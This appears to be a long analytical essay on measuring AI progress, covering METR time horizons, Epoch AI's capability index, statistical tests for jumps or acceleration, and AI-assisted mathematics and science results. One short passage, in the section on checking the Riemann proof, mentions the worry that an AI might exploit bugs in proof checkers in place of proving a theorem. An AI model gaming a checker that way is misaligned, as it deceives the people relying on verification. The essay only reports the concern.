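The last change is large mainly because Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a few public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. If that is right, a few tasks can add almost five hours to a model's horizon even when the developer hasn't trained on them. METR's confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction, generally cover these alternatives. METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than choice of method.

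METR warned in May 2026 that time horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, came with a new version of the chart. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and others that it estimates would take people far longer. Timing people on such tasks is expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human times from how well AI models do on each task. That would be much cheaper, but the times would no longer be independent evidence of the tasks' difficulty.

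Growth rates are more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't affect how fast they grow, but an error that grew with task length would, for instance if METR happened to give the harder tasks to stronger people.

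Changing the tasks can also change the measured growth rate. When METR moved from its original 170 tasks to a set of 228, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

### Whether capability has a unit

Even perfect measurements would leave the problem of choosing a scale. AI progress looks like a fairly straight line on a chart of the ECI, but it curves sharply upward on a chart of time horizons in hours. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that these are essentially the same picture with a stretched axis, and that neither shows how fast capability itself is growing. To show that, a scale would need units that represent the same amount of improvement at every level, as a degree represents the same amount of warming at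 any temperature. Scoring 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test doesn't make someone 50 percent better at mathematics than a person who scores 4.

Equal increases in a model's time horizon clearly aren't equal gains in capability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If every added hour were the same gain, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

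Counting doublings instead of hours avoids this absurd result, but doublings may not be equal steps. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The essay on the y-axis also suggests that horizons may grow exponentially partly because the time a person needs rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. If so, steady progress by AI through harder tasks will look exponential in human hours.

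The spacing of ECI scores depends on the assumed S-curve. Under a logistic curve, going from 88 to 98 percent on a benchmark counts for almost twice as much as going from 27 to 50. Under a straight line that stops at 0 and 100, it counts for less than half as much. Both fit the benchmark data about equally well. The essay treats this as a fairly minor problem, since changing the curve leaves the broad picture much the same.

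A bigger worry is that people design benchmarks around the models available at the time. Tests of reasoning became more common as reasoning models spread, which could have biased the scale toward what the new models did best. METR's tasks may have a similar bias, so the two measures could agree because they share it.

### What survives a change of scale

Some claims about capability hold whatever unit is used. If two scales always rank capability in the same order, an increasing function converts one into the other by stretching or compressing it. The function is continuous if it has no jumps. A hypothetical series of six models, each released a year apart, shows what this stretching can and can't change.

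| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon (minutes) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Doublings since year 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Another stretched scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

No model falls between years 3 and 4 on any of these scales, because stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the models, but the size of the gap depends on the scale. In doublings, the gap is three times as large as any other step. In minutes, it is smaller than the ordinary step from 64 to 128. On the third scale, it is the same size as every other step, so it doesn't look like a jump.

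A true gap is a range of capability levels that progress skips entirely, and stretching the scale continuously cannot create or remove one. Showing that a true gap exists requires many closely spaced models, since any six models will have gaps between their levels. The more common claim, that a model rose further than the trend predicted, depends on which scale is used.

Claims of smooth acceleration are even less secure, because changing the scale can turn any smoothly rising curve into a straight line. For example, a quantity that doubles every year rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. "AI progress is gradually accelerating" therefore means little until someone says what unit progress is measured in and why that unit matters.

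A sudden change of pace is an intermediate case. Suppose the slope of a trend doubles overnight. Stretching the scale smoothly multiplies the slopes just before and just after the change by the same factor, so the second is still twice the first. But a scale with its own kink at that level can cancel the change, or produce one where there was none. This could happen with METR's tasks, which combine a set of very short ones with a set of longer ones. The essay argues that the boundary between the two sets could make steady progress appear to speed up.

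Stretching the vertical axis doesn't change when AI first reached a given level, how many months a competitor took to match it, or how long AI took to get from a lower threshold to a higher one. In the example, if competitors later needed two years to get from the year-3 level to the year-4 level, the gap equals two years of their progress however the scale is stretched.

### Whether prediction can justify a scale

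People who use these scales can reply that a measure is more trustworthy if it predicts data that weren't used to build it. Epoch AI says that the ECI is linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in the ECI. Ho and colleagues tested the scale against METR's time horizons, which weren't among its inputs. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon using about 60 percent of the models and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85 percent of the variation, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) likewise treats the clear trend in time horizons as a sign that they measure something real.

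This is good evidence that models differ in a general ability and that both measures rank them in a similar order. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the gaps between models. The y-axis essay reports that ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order. A list of ranks would therefore probably predict time horizons nearly as well as the scores do, even though the steps in a ranking need not be equal gains in capability.

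A better test is to compare how well different spacings predict results that weren't used to fit them. Nguyen and Fithian did this by holding back groups of tasks and predicting whether AI would pass them. Their curve, which is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, did better than a straight line in the logarithm of human time on all twelve of their accuracy measures. So data can support one spacing over another for a specific purpose, in this case predicting success on software tasks. A different spacing might work better for another purpose, such as predicting how much companies will pay for a model.

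## How to test the record for a jump or a change of pace

The basic test for a break is to fit a line to the early scores, extend it, and compare it with the later scores. A constant gap indicates a jump, and a widening gap indicates a change of pace.

Real records are harder to interpret because only a few models set them, the scores are noisy, and several kinds of curve usually fit about equally well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) handles these problems carefully, and its procedure would work for almost any measure of capability.

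### How Epoch AI looked for an acceleration

Epoch AI used four measures: the ECI, METR's 50 percent time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML. It took the logarithm of the time horizon so steady doubling appears as a straight line.

It then selected which models to count in four ways. One keeps only the models that beat every earlier model, and another keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turn the records into daily values, either by holding the best score flat until the next record or by drawing a straight line between records. The straight line matters because companies that release models more often can otherwise seem to be progressing faster when they aren't. The main conclusions were the same all four ways.

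Next came eight candidate curves, where *y* is the score and *t* is time.

| Curve | Formula | What it means for progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | Constant pace |
| Two lines | A separate *a* + *bt* for reasoning models and for others | A jump, a change of pace, or both |
| Line with at most one break | One or two straight segments | A break only if it improves the fit enough |
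| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | The pace rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Acceleration that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | The pace rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | The score goes to infinity at a fixed date |

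A curve with more adjustable numbers will usually pass closer to the points it was fitted to, even if it is only fitting noise. So Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted scores that hadn't been used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors on later models. Then it added the next model, fitted the curves again, and repeated this until the data ran out.

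Epoch AI decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. It squared the errors, averaged them and took the square root, which gives large misses more weight. A curve that misses by 1, 1 and 4 points gets an error of about 2.4, although its average miss is 2.

Finally, Epoch AI checked whether the top-ranked curve depended on a few observations. It removed one model at a time, or a tenth of the daily data at a time, and ranked the curves again. It also counted a curve among the best if it ranked above the original top curve in at least 5 percent of these reruns. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check rather than a formal statistical test.

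The two lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started above the other models and then improved two to three times as fast, so there was both a jump and a change of pace. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fit it best.

The evidence that progress sped up is considerably better than the evidence that it did so all at once. On each of the three measures, several smoothly accelerating curves also did well. The term "reasoning model" also loosely covers several changes that arrived within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer.

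Epoch AI refitted the two lines using ECI data from September 1, 2026. The index rose about 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. On September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6. The jump was therefore about 4.7 points, or nine months of progress at the old pace.

By June 2026, the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the old line would have been. The jump accounts for a quarter of that gap and the faster pace for the rest. The jump is also less certain than the faster pace, because a single model released in September 2024 could easily have scored 135 under either line.

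### Why the estimates of the speed-up differ

Other analyses of the same two measures give different figures.

| Measure | Comparison | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Two lines, by type of model | 6.4 points a year | 14.2 points a year | 2.2 times |
| ECI | One line that bends in April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 times |
| Time horizon | One line that bends in October 2024 | – | – | 1.4 times |
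| Time horizon | Trend since 2019 and trend since 2024 | Doubles every 196 days | Doubles every 89 days | 2.2 times |

The bent lines come from an earlier Epoch AI analysis of 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend and kept the one that gave the smallest errors. The 90 percent range for the speed-up in the ECI is 1.3 to 3.1 times, so most of these figures are compatible.

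The range for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it ends before the first reasoning model came out. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because a bent line can't jump. Its two halves have to meet, so if the scores did jump, the line has to bend early to reach the higher level. When extended backward, Epoch AI's reasoning line crosses the other line around February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. We would therefore expect an early bend if reasoning models caused both a jump and a faster pace.

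The apparent acceleration also depends on where the comparison starts. In the data behind the bent line, the best ECI score rose by 17 to 22 points in the fifteen months before GPT-4's release in March 2023, depending on which of two December 2021 models is used as the starting point. It then rose by less than 2 points in the next thirteen months. The earlier rate is about as fast as progress since 2024, so part of the acceleration may have been the end of a lull. The two-line comparison starts with GPT-4, which makes the old pace look especially slow. However, the early scores are very uncertain. GPT-4's 90 percent range, for example, runs from 115 to 133.

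The statistical support for the bend is moderate. By the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalizes extra parameters, the data favored the bent line over a straight one by a factor of about 5.7. That would raise a prior probability of 50 percent for a bend to about 85 percent, but a prior of 10 percent to only about 39 percent. This analysis didn't test smooth acceleration, which is one reason the April study is better.

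Much of the disagreement about time-horizon trends comes from the different periods they cover. METR's doubling time of 196 days, or seven months rounded up, covers the whole period since 2019. That period includes the recent fast years, so comparing the recent pace with this figure understates how much the pace changed. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. With METR's original tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days (3.6 months) instead of 89 days.

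Doubling times for a single year depend on even fewer models. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 so far in 2025. He had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might cause a jump to eight-hour horizons by then, but he saw somewhat faster progress than before and no very large jumps.

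The uneven difficulty of METR's tasks could also create a false acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so a steadily improving AI's time horizon should rise quickly through that range and more slowly afterward. On METR's original tasks, growth sped up instead. The horizon doubled about every 175 days between a GPT-4 model of November 2023 (8.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 (56 minutes), then about every 115 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 (289 minutes). The acceleration therefore looks real, at least on software tasks.

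This method can't show whether there was a jump when the estimates are too uncertain, as they are for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. It came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised the estimated horizon from roughly 5 hours to 12. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, so the improvement over Opus 4.5 could be almost nothing or thirteenfold.

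### Whether coding and mathematics stand for other work

The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics. As Epoch AI points out, AI companies have targeted these subjects, and a computer can check the answers automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. By contrast, it can take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. The acceleration may therefore be largest in the subjects where reinforcement learning works best. Because the three measures overlap in subject, their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measures would be.

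WeirdML scores suggest that the acceleration may not extend even to all coding. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their recent training on those conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change of pace.

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require more judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that current models are weak at such tasks. To measure how fast models are improving at them, METR would need results on the same tasks from several generations of models.

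Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares growth using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about the length of the tasks AI completes inside those companies. The 80 percent time horizons predicted from the models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

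The difference in length is less damaging to the benchmarks than it seems, because some real tasks may be impossible for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a missing password. If 15 percent are, an AI has to succeed at 94 percent of the possible tasks to succeed at 80 percent of all tasks. On METR's curve for Opus 4.6, that requirement alone would cut the 80 percent horizon from 70 minutes to about 7. The slower growth is a more serious challenge, because a fixed share of impossible tasks explains it less easily. But the evidence for it is only four months of data from one company, and it would be unfair to accept that here after doubting similar evidence for jumps.

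### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is probably the best-known candidate for a recent jump. Anthropic's earlier models had followed a fairly straight line on the company's own version of the ECI, and Mythos Preview scored well above that line. Anthropic's version includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

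Anthropic estimated the speed-up by fitting a steeper line to the latest models. With the break at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the same scores but the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28.

A more informative measure is how many months ahead of the trend Mythos Preview was. On Anthropic's chart, read by eye, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months later. At the trend rate of 15.5 points a year, an 8-point gain takes about six months, so Mythos Preview was about four months early. The apparent speed-up is those four months divided by the number of months since the supposed break, plus 1.

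| Time since the supposed break | Apparent speed-up from a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 2 months | 3 times |
| 1 month | 5 times |
| 2 weeks | 9 times |

The calculated speed-up grows without limit as the break is placed closer to the new model, but the lead stays at four months. That figure isn't exact, since Anthropic's steepest line implies a gain of about 11 points in those two months, which would put Mythos Preview nearly seven months ahead.

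Both figures, and the nine-month jump that came with reasoning models, are far below the ten-year minimum that AI Impacts used for jumps in other technologies. But AI could hardly have met that minimum. Ten years of progress at the current pace is about 140 ECI points, more than twice the gap between LLaMA-7B in February 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Nobody knows what the trend of the past few years would have produced over the next ten, either, so missing the ten-year minimum is poor evidence that progress is smooth.

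For a short record, a more useful test is whether a model scores outside the range expected from past scatter. In April 2026, Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the next record-setting model extended about 5 points above its trend line. If scores on Anthropic's index scatter by a similar amount, and Opus 4.6 was on its trend line, Mythos Preview was at the edge of the range. That makes it a plausible jump, but one such model among a dozen or so wouldn't be surprising even if the trend hadn't changed.

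Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. This is weak evidence against a lasting change of pace, because nine days left almost no time for Mythos Preview to help build Opus 4.7. The two models may also not be comparable, since Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus. If it used far more computing power, it could have been ahead of the trend over time but on trend for its size. Anthropic hasn't published enough for outsiders to check this. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said it didn't know whether the faster pace would continue.

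Later data allow for both a jump and a change of pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew a chart of Anthropic's index that METR published in November and left out the smaller Sonnet models. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the scores well. One person chose these lines to fit a handful of models, so the match shows that the explanation is possible but gives little reason to prefer it.

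### Errors that create or hide a break

The most common error, as with Mythos Preview, is to choose the date of the break after seeing the scores. Ten independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one. Tests of neighboring dates share most of their data, so the chance is lower for a search over dates, but still well above 5 percent. It helps to have a reason for the date that doesn't come from the scores. The release of the first reasoning models is a fairly good reason, although people settled on it partly because they already knew progress had sped up around then.

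Release dates can produce a similar illusion, because the best public score stays flat until a company releases a better model. No model in Epoch AI's September table beat the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored on the ECI on June 9, 2026, so progress seemed to have stopped for the summer. Then OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166, compared with 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released eight weeks earlier. That is a rate of 26 points a year, nearly twice the trend. But the line Epoch AI had fitted to models released up to June predicted 165.3 for September 3, so Astra was almost exactly on schedule, even though its results on ARC-AGI-3 looked like a leap. Mythos Preview would likewise have been on Anthropic's old trend if the company had announced it in August instead of April.

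Counting only public models adds another source of error, because companies can change how long they hold a model back. Suppose that over one year a company cuts the delay between finishing a model and releasing it from six months to three. The public then sees fifteen months of progress in twelve, a 25 percent speed-up, although the research is going no faster. If companies instead start holding their best models back for longer, faster progress inside the companies may not show up in public scores for some time. Epoch AI's September table doesn't include Mythos Preview.

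Combining several companies' scores into one record can create a bend even when no company has changed pace. If one company starts at 100 points and gains 5 a year, while another starts at 90 and gains 10 a year, the second overtakes the first after two years, and the best score in the industry then rises twice as fast. A single company's record can also mislead, because a sudden gain might only mean that the company has caught up with its rivals. Analysts should plot both the combined record and each company separately, and they shouldn't treat a company's first model in a new, larger tier as the next step in an older line.

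The best protection against all of these errors is to publish a forecast and wait. A jump of less than about 5 points would be hard to detect on Epoch AI's line, because it would fall inside the 90 percent range. A change of pace would eventually be obvious. If the pace had doubled in June 2026, the best public model should have scored about 172 by late October, compared with about 167 on the existing line. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23 that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place. They didn't give the top score, but it was probably about 168, because Astra had been 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1 in Lee's comparison.

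A second doubling of the public pace therefore looks unlikely up to that point. That doesn't contradict METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the assessment as finding that progress at that one company was about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

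Even this comparison must allow for changes in the index. The same model, Fable 5.1, had 164 points in Lee's comparison and 166 in October. Epoch AI re-estimates every score as new results arrive, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that it also changed its statistical method in 2026. Two points is about seven weeks of progress at the current pace, so a test for a break should use scores from a single edition of the index.

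## How to judge whether AI does expert-level scientific work

Benchmarks test AI on questions that someone else has chosen and usually already answered. A scientist has to choose a question, find an approach, carry it out, check the result and see what matters about it. An AI could be better than any expert at one of these steps and useless at another, so judging each result requires knowing which steps the AI did.

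A doctoral student may spend three years proving a theorem that a supervisor picked, using a method the supervisor suggested. That is expert-level work, but it doesn't show that the student could run a research group. News reports about AI discoveries often leave out who chose the problem and suggested the method. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Quo Vadis?* that the human role can already shrink to setting the objective, prompting the AI and supervising it. That description fits some recent results much better than others.

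How often the AI failed also matters, because a headline about one solved problem looks the same whether the AI made ten attempts or ten thousand.

### What AI has done in mathematics

Mathematics is the strongest case for a transition within a single field. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. But these problems have known answers, so the scores measure only the ability to find an approach and carry it out.

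On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 open math problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, people chose the problems but in most cases supplied only a single prompt. The model apparently found most of the approaches itself.

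The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It says that all the interesting points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, which would mean that the number of primes up to any given size stays very close to a known formula. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with an unreleased version of the company's model Claude.

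Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had the two of them combine two ideas that worked in a much simpler setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the full problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", with one startling suggestion after another. His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16. So Alpöge chose the question and did a good part of the work of finding an approach, and Claude did much of the rest in about six weeks.

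Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI couldn't have done this alone, and that an exceptional mathematician drove the whole process. Alpöge's account supports Marcus's view that the guidance was important, but it doesn't establish whether the AI needed it. Testing that would require giving the same model the same problem without Alpöge.

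A result from December 2 seems to have needed less human help. Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. This decades-old problem is whether every transformation of a certain well-behaved kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. The paper constructs a transformation that doesn't. According to the Spanish mathematics blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks. If that account is complete, people contributed the question and some of the checking.

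### Who checks the result and who understands it

Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, puts its length at 250,000 pages, which is far too long for anyone to referee in the usual way.

Within a day, volunteers had checked it by computer. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they confirmed:

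1. The Lean statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves exactly that statement and not some similar one.
4. Several independent programs accept the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker checked the whole proof in 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so AI helped with this step too, but the checkers give the same answer whoever runs them.

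Bugs in the checkers were a more serious worry. Breitner (2026), who wrote one of the checkers, recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people wondered whether an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He hasn't seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. He and others responded by building more checkers, including some with formal proofs that they are correct. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to pass every checker used on it.

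The first item in the list is easier to get wrong. Lean accepts a valid proof even if the formal statement doesn't match the intended claim. Experts had vetted the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge released his proof, but most new theorems don't have a vetted statement in advance. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) gives an example from November 23, when Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. Anthropic noted in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether its Lean statements matched the claims in ordinary mathematical language.

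Many AI proofs don't have even this much checking. According to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, about 45 percent of OpenAI's October papers came with code that a computer can check, which leaves roughly 400 that depend on human readers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) says a sign error invalidated the argument in one of the papers and a construction that two others relied on. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it counts only errors that were found within a day.

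Mathematicians have barely begun the last step, seeing what matters, for the Riemann proof. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must be something people can share, follow and learn from, and that the recent AI results don't qualify. This is partly an argument about the word "proof", since the hypothesis is true whether or not anyone understands why. But mathematicians did hope to learn from a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, saying that people value the problem partly because solving it should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Williams says the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains either.

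That may change quickly. By late November, a group had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length, according to VentureBeat. A specialist can also read a five-page paper on invariant subspaces, so unreadable length seems particular to this proof rather than general to AI mathematics.

### A jump or a steady rise

The sequence of results looks like a jump. Williams notes that OpenAI announced a language model's first solution of a somewhat famous problem exactly six months before the Riemann proof. The solution of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem followed in September, and the October release came between that and the Riemann proof. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end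 of the year.

Open math problems are a peculiar way to measure AI progress, because mathematicians have already solved the problems that are easy for them. A steadily improving AI will therefore solve almost no open problems until it reaches roughly the level of human experts, and then it will solve a lot. Suppose people have solved every problem with a difficulty below 100, and there are ten open problems for every point of difficulty above that. An AI whose ability rises steadily would solve no open problems until it passed 100, and then ten more for each point it gained.

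| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest problem the AI can solve | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Open problems solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |

The AI improves by ten points each time, but the number of open problems it solves jumps from zero to 100 in one step. In reality the jump is less sharp, because AI and people find different things difficult. Some problems that people left open are relatively easy for AI, so steady improvement should produce a few minor results before a large number of results arrive together. This is roughly what happened: AI solved a series of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős before it solved the most famous ones.

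Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes the good point that until November, one could reasonably suspect AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. That is harder to believe of the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. This is evidence of how capable AI has become, but gradual progress could have led to the same level of capability.

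To tell a jump from a steady rise, researchers would need to test several successive models on the same problems, with the same software and computing power. The problems would have to range from competition questions, through theorems published too recently to be in any model's training data, to open problems. If progress is steady, each model should solve somewhat harder problems than the last, whereas in a jump one model would solve much harder problems than the model before it. OpenAI's list of 4,000 problems would be a good source for the hardest part of the test, if the company published it along with the failures and the scores of its older models.

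Older and newer models need the same computing power for a fair comparison, because a difference could account for some of the rise in performance. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the October results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, so giving an older model only ten minutes per problem would be unfair.

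The closest thing to this test is the rest of FrontierMath, where the best scores were 10 percent in April 2025, 27 percent in August, about 40 percent in December and 94 percent in September 2026. Percentages are misleading near 100 percent, so the odds of success (the chance of solving a problem divided by the chance of failing) are a better measure. The odds rose about 3-fold in the first four months, a little under 2-fold in the next four, and then an average of 4- to 5-fold every four months. This progress is very fast and probably getting faster. No single leap stands out, but one could have occurred during the last interval, which covers nearly nine months.

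On this evidence, AI's mathematical ability more likely climbed steeply, reaching the level of open problems in 2026, than jumped suddenly. The effects still count as a transition, because within a year AI went from contributing almost nothing to the famous open problems to solving several of them.

### Work without a quick check

A proof is unusual among scientific results because a computer can check it in minutes. In physics, even an error-free calculation doesn't show that nature works the way the calculation assumes.

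VentureBeat describes two November results that show the difference. In one, the physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy for a problem about defining the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles, on a grid of points. GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof work, partly in Lean. Craig calls the outcome "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". In the other, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford and OpenAI worked with Astra on an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity. The proposal reproduces some accepted formulas, such as the one for the entropy of a black hole. This is encouraging, but anyone constructing such a theory would aim to reproduce them. Physicists were still disputing the proposal in late November.

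Judging results in biology can take even longer. In September, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists use to edit genes. Finding out what the new system does takes laboratory experiments, and CNN reported in October that nobody yet knew.

It is also unclear how much of the discovery was Claude's. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it hadn't trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team couldn't see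 them.

If Mestre is right about the guidance, the AI carried out a very large search, but people did more to decide where to look. Both sides could be honest and still disagree about this, since a few words in a prompt can contain most of an idea. The prompts and the agents' logs would help settle the question more than further statements would, and anyone claiming an AI discovery should publish them.

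Choosing what to work on is harder to test than proving a theorem, and AI scores much lower on the few tests that exist. In METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, models fell short both at designing tests of AI and at scoring philosophical arguments, but they are improving at the design task. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A borderline acceptable design can apparently still be of no use to METR's staff.

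Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR has too few of these tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them. One step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year could be the start of a rapid rise or the result of a few lenient scores.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures a related skill, judging which of two research proposals is better. Experienced researchers scored 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test kept only pairs on which they felt strongly. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher.

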